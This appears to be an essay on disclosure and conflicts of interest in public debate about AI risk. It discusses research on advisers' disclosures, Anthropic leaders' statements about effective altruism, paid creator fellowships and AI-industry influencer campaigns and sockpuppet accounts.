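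Disclosure can also fail to protect the audience. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar close up suggested a figure. When advisers were paid more for high guesses, their suggestions averaged about $20 if the guessers didn't know about the incentive and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew allowed for the bias, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt the warning entitled them to, or because they expected guessers to discount their advice.

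Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found another unwanted effect of disclosure in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013). People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. Someone watching a sponsored video at home feels little of this pressure.

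The experiments that come closest to comparing early disclosure with later exposure used mock trials. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave 257 students versions of a criminal case in which damaging evidence about the defendant was absent, came from the prosecutor, or came first from the defendant's lawyer. The evidence did less harm when the defence raised it first, apparently because this made the lawyer more credible. A second study, with 148 students and a civil case, had the same result. But Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the early admission was a tactic.

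Neither set of trials shows that honesty always benefits the speaker, since an undiscovered secret does the speaker no harm. Suppose that disclosing a sponsor makes a warning 5 points less persuasive, while exposure by a critic makes it 15 points less persuasive (the figures are invented). A speaker who cared only about persuasion would conceal the sponsor whenever the chance of exposure was below 5/15, or one in three. The duty to disclose can't depend on that calculation, because the audience needs the information just as much when exposure is unlikely.

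### Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism

In 2025 *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it, didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

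Members of the effective altruism movement complained that these answers left out a great deal. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had helped build some of the movement's main institutions and had joined Anthropic that January. The couple's 2017 wedding website described them as excited about effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. The trust that can exercise significant control over Anthropic included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and several of the movement's largest donors had been early investors in the company.

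It helps to separate three things a speaker might do about a connection of this kind:

| What the speaker does | Example | Is it deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't volunteer it | She gives a talk on computer security without mentioning that she signed the pledge | Rarely, because the tie has little bearing on the subject |
| Disputes the label | "I share some of their ideas, but I don't call myself one of them" | No, if it is true and she doesn't use it to avoid questions about particular ties |
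| Denies a fact when asked | "I've never had anything to do with them" | Yes, it is a lie if she remembers signing |

Amodei disputed a label. She may have stopped identifying with the movement, and nobody has shown otherwise. Her remark about not being the expert is more troublesome. It may be true compared with a founder such as William MacAskill, but many readers would take it to mean that she knew little about the subject. She did not deny any specific connection in the quoted answers, but someone who knew only those answers would badly underestimate how closely the company and the movement were linked. She could have prevented that with one more sentence, for example by saying that she no longer used the term but that her husband had been a leading figure in the movement and several colleagues had signed its pledge.

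One of her defenders, an Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist, thought the quotations were misleading in isolation, but added that it is very hard to look good when a journalist is searching your past statements for hypocrisy. Another read the answers as a polite way of saying "I don't want to talk about this", which most people would not treat as a factual claim. Defenders also pointed out that Askell lists her pledge on her own website, which suggests she wasn't trying to hide it, and that some of Anthropic's fiercest critics are also effective altruists, so accepting the label might suggest an agreement that doesn't exist. Several people thought it was unfair to quote a wedding website.

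Politeness is a better reason for a coded refusal at a dinner party than in a magazine interview, because readers who have never met the speaker can't be expected to recognise one. Amodei could also have declined to comment. Critics used the wedding website to check a public statement rather than to attack the marriage, though they had enough evidence without it.

Anthropic's connection to effective altruism (EA) matters to listeners mainly because warnings from Anthropic and from an EA charity aren't independent. But it also counts against the theory that Anthropic's warnings are marketing, since some of its leaders spent time with people worried about AI before they had a product to sell. These leaders played down the connection, and with it some of the best evidence of their sincerity.

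### "EA adjacent"

After FTX collapsed, many people who had worked in or learned from effective altruism (EA) began to describe themselves as "EA adjacent". Critics within EA call this cowardice, and say that people are protecting themselves from a scandal they had no part in. Others say that people felt let down by the movement's leaders, disagreed with its direction on AI, or feared that outsiders would assume they held every view associated with it. The habit is older than FTX. Effective altruists had long been reluctant to treat their movement as an identity, and some preferred to describe it as a question about how to do good.

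Those who want more openness argue that individual caution creates a collective problem. If people keep quiet about the movement when their work goes well, while journalists report its role in every scandal, the public will hear only about the scandals. Opponents reply that good ideas spread further without the movement's name attached, and that a politician should be free to adopt an idea without joining the movement.

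This dispute is about what members owe their movement, but what speakers owe an audience depends on their connection to it. Someone who has read a few books and gives to a charity that GiveWell recommends can fairly call herself "adjacent", but the word is evasive from someone whose salary comes from an EA foundation, at least when she is promoting the foundation's views to legislators.

One anecdote is encouraging for speakers who disclose such ties. An AI governance organisation had always told its contacts about its founders' links to effective altruism and its funding. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and many people blamed effective altruists, the organisation's contacts outside the movement reportedly asked it for an explanation instead of turning away. The story comes from an advocate of openness, and organisations that lost contacts may be less likely to share their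 experiences.

### Creators paid by AI safety groups

Disclosure is a more pressing question when a group pays someone else to deliver its message, because the audience may not know the payer exists. ControlAI is a British group that campaigns on extinction risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on its YouTube channel drew a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap" and that the public now gets much of its information from creators.

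ControlAI was paying for the creators' credibility as well as access to their viewers. People who hear its concerns on a channel they trust may assume the presenter shares them. Hank Green, SciShow's best-known presenter, said in a statement that he takes a range of views on AI seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". He added that he wants to expose viewers to different opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is a reasonable defence of taking the sponsorship if viewers knew about it. The newspaper calls the episode sponsored but doesn't report what either video told viewers about the payment.

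Other groups train creators instead of buying single videos. The Frame Fellowship brought 11 of them to San Francisco for eight weeks in early 2026. A listing on an EA website, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend. In return, 60 per cent of what fellows published during the programme had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One of the founders writes in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content that drew an estimated 7 million views, and that 60 per cent of the fellows later received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.

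The Future of Life Institute has separately funded 30 creator projects. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, it openly asks for people who already have a following. In its pitch for another paid fellowship, Mox called such videos an opportunity for "attention arbitrage" and estimated that each dollar would buy about 120 minutes of viewing.

A fellow may believe everything she posts, but the subsidy affects how often she posts about AI. Viewers who notice several favourite creators taking up the subject at once could mistake the effect of a funding programme for a spontaneous change of opinion. A one-line disclosure in each video, or at least in her profile, would prevent this. Disclosure matters more in Frame's second programme, which placed some of its 14 fellows with organisations. According to *Meet the Fellows*, one will work with the Center for AI Safety, and an investigative journalist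 will make videos with the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies.

A looser arrangement is harder to judge. In July 2026 nearly 60 creators lived rent-free for a month in Berkeley at a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports that organisers tried hard to convince the creators they didn't have to post about AI at all. Ronny Fernandez, an organiser, said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking existential risk seriously. The reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that argued this. Another organiser hoped that some of the creators would become famous, so that "if we ever need to call on them, then we can".

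When Transformer asked about the charge of manufacturing a grassroots movement, one fellow replied, "That does fit the technical definition." Another said that artists have always needed resources and succeed only if people connect with them. The second reply answers the complaint that subsidised work can't be sincere, but it doesn't address the complaint that viewers don't know about the subsidy. A fellow needn't mention the bootcamp when she posts a joke about her ex-boyfriend, but she should mention it if she posts a warning about extinction because the organisers asked her to, even a year later.

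Funding can reach journalism in a similar way. An NBC News reporter wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics against its critics, including the Future of Life Institute. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the reporter and that the Institute partly funds Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure only after OpenAI complained. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, and OpenAI didn't object to the reporting itself. The article may have been accurate, but NBC should have disclosed the funding from the start. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which promises on its *Editorial standards and ethics* page to disclose such relationships when it reports on its funders.

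### Influencers and anonymous accounts on the industry's side

The other side has much more money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which can do the same without disclosing their donors. The total includes money from Anthropic, so these donors don't all want the same rules.

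Build American AI is a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes many proposals to regulate AI. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* that marketing agencies working for the nonprofit were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Lorenz knew about the offers because she had received one.

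*Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, describes one of the campaign's earlier posts, in which an Instagram creator with 1.4 million followers praised American technology on 1 April. The post was marked as an advertisement, but *Wired* found that it didn't name the advertiser. When The Insider checked later, someone had added a line about a partnership with Build American AI. Followers who saw the original version knew that somebody had paid for it, but not the more useful fact that the payer had a stake in AI policy.

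Another problem with the suggested script for the videos about China was that it had the influencer say she had just found out how hard China was trying to overtake the United States, and that she worried about her children's data. If she had known for years, or had no children, she would be lying about herself, even with a label at the bottom of the screen.

In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link the super PAC to anonymous accounts on X. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, so he has a side in this dispute. One account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers in July 2025. It began posting about AI that October, around the time the group began campaigning. Another, "Jonathan Doomer", claimed to be a man who had quit his job to warn people about AI. It started posting about AI on the same day as the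 first, and the two accounts argued with each other. The timing is suggestive, but on its own it could be a coincidence.

Anonymity alone doesn't deceive readers, because they can see that they don't know who is speaking. A frightened employee may have good reason to post without a name. But if an opponent of regulation invented the Jonathan Doomer account, it misled readers about who was speaking and what worried people are like. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, notes that one of the account's posts showed an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's home, and that people associated with the super PAC blamed the attack on inflammatory language from doomers.

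Johnston had also reported that a contractor for Build American AI was using invented, AI-generated journalists to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes what appears to be the same affair, involving a site called Acutus and its fictitious reporter "Michael Chen". PauseAI was one of the site's targets. Even if Leading the Future knew nothing, an organisation that pays for persuasion should find out whose names will appear on it.

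OpenAI's account of its connection resembles Anthropic's answers about effective altruism. The company told *Wired* that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no funding or other support. But Greg Brockman, its president, had donated $25 million to Leading the Future, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had helped set it up. OpenAI's statement can be literally true and still leave readers thinking that its leaders were not involved. In June OpenAI published a fuller account, which acknowledged Brockman's support, described it as personal, and said that no outside political group speaks for the company. Obsolete reports that the director of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message that month, which OpenAI disputed.

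Some election ads name their sponsor but don't explain the sponsor's interest in the race. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praises a Utah Democrat for having fought back against Trump's MAGA movement and another that praises a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither line is about AI. A voter who looked up the sponsor would find a committee's name, and would have to search further to learn why people in the AI industry cared who won.

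### Borrowed authority

A speaker can also seem to have authority she lacks. Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, was already well known in Washington as head of the Digital First Project, and congressional committees and the White House had quoted him. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* links the project to American Resolve, a nonprofit that the political consultancy Targeted Victory set up and that appears to send money back to the consultancy. A congressional aide might weigh the same arguments differently if they came from someone a consultancy pays rather than the head of a policy project.

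Numbers can serve the same purpose as titles. Build American AI has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or about a dollar each. People who click on an advertisement may sincerely agree with it, but "grassroots" suggests that they organised themselves.

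Groups that warn about AI have impressive names too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety could all be mistaken for university departments, but they are nonprofits. Such names are common among nonprofits and mislead few people in politics, but they might mislead a television viewer. A presenter can quickly prevent this by introducing the group as "a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI".

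Titles need similar care. "Doctor" in front of a warning about AI suggests relevant training, so a speaker whose doctorate is in chemistry should say so. A title that seems unrelated can also be relevant. Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics, for example, was for work on neural networks. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research introduces himself to strangers in bars as an AI researcher. This is accurate because Palisade studies how AI systems evade control, but a listener may wrongly imagine a scientist who designs chatbots. If the conversation turns to what governments should do, Ladish should mention that he also works to persuade the public.

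Famous signatories mislead people less often, because hardly anyone thinks Prince Harry, who signed the 2025 statement, is an expert on superintelligence. But organisers can mislead people later by overstating what the signatures support. An article in The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute as saying that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". All four had endorsed a declaration with priorities such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. The article notes that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, so a campaigner who cited them in support of a warning about extinction would be attributing to them a view they may not hold.
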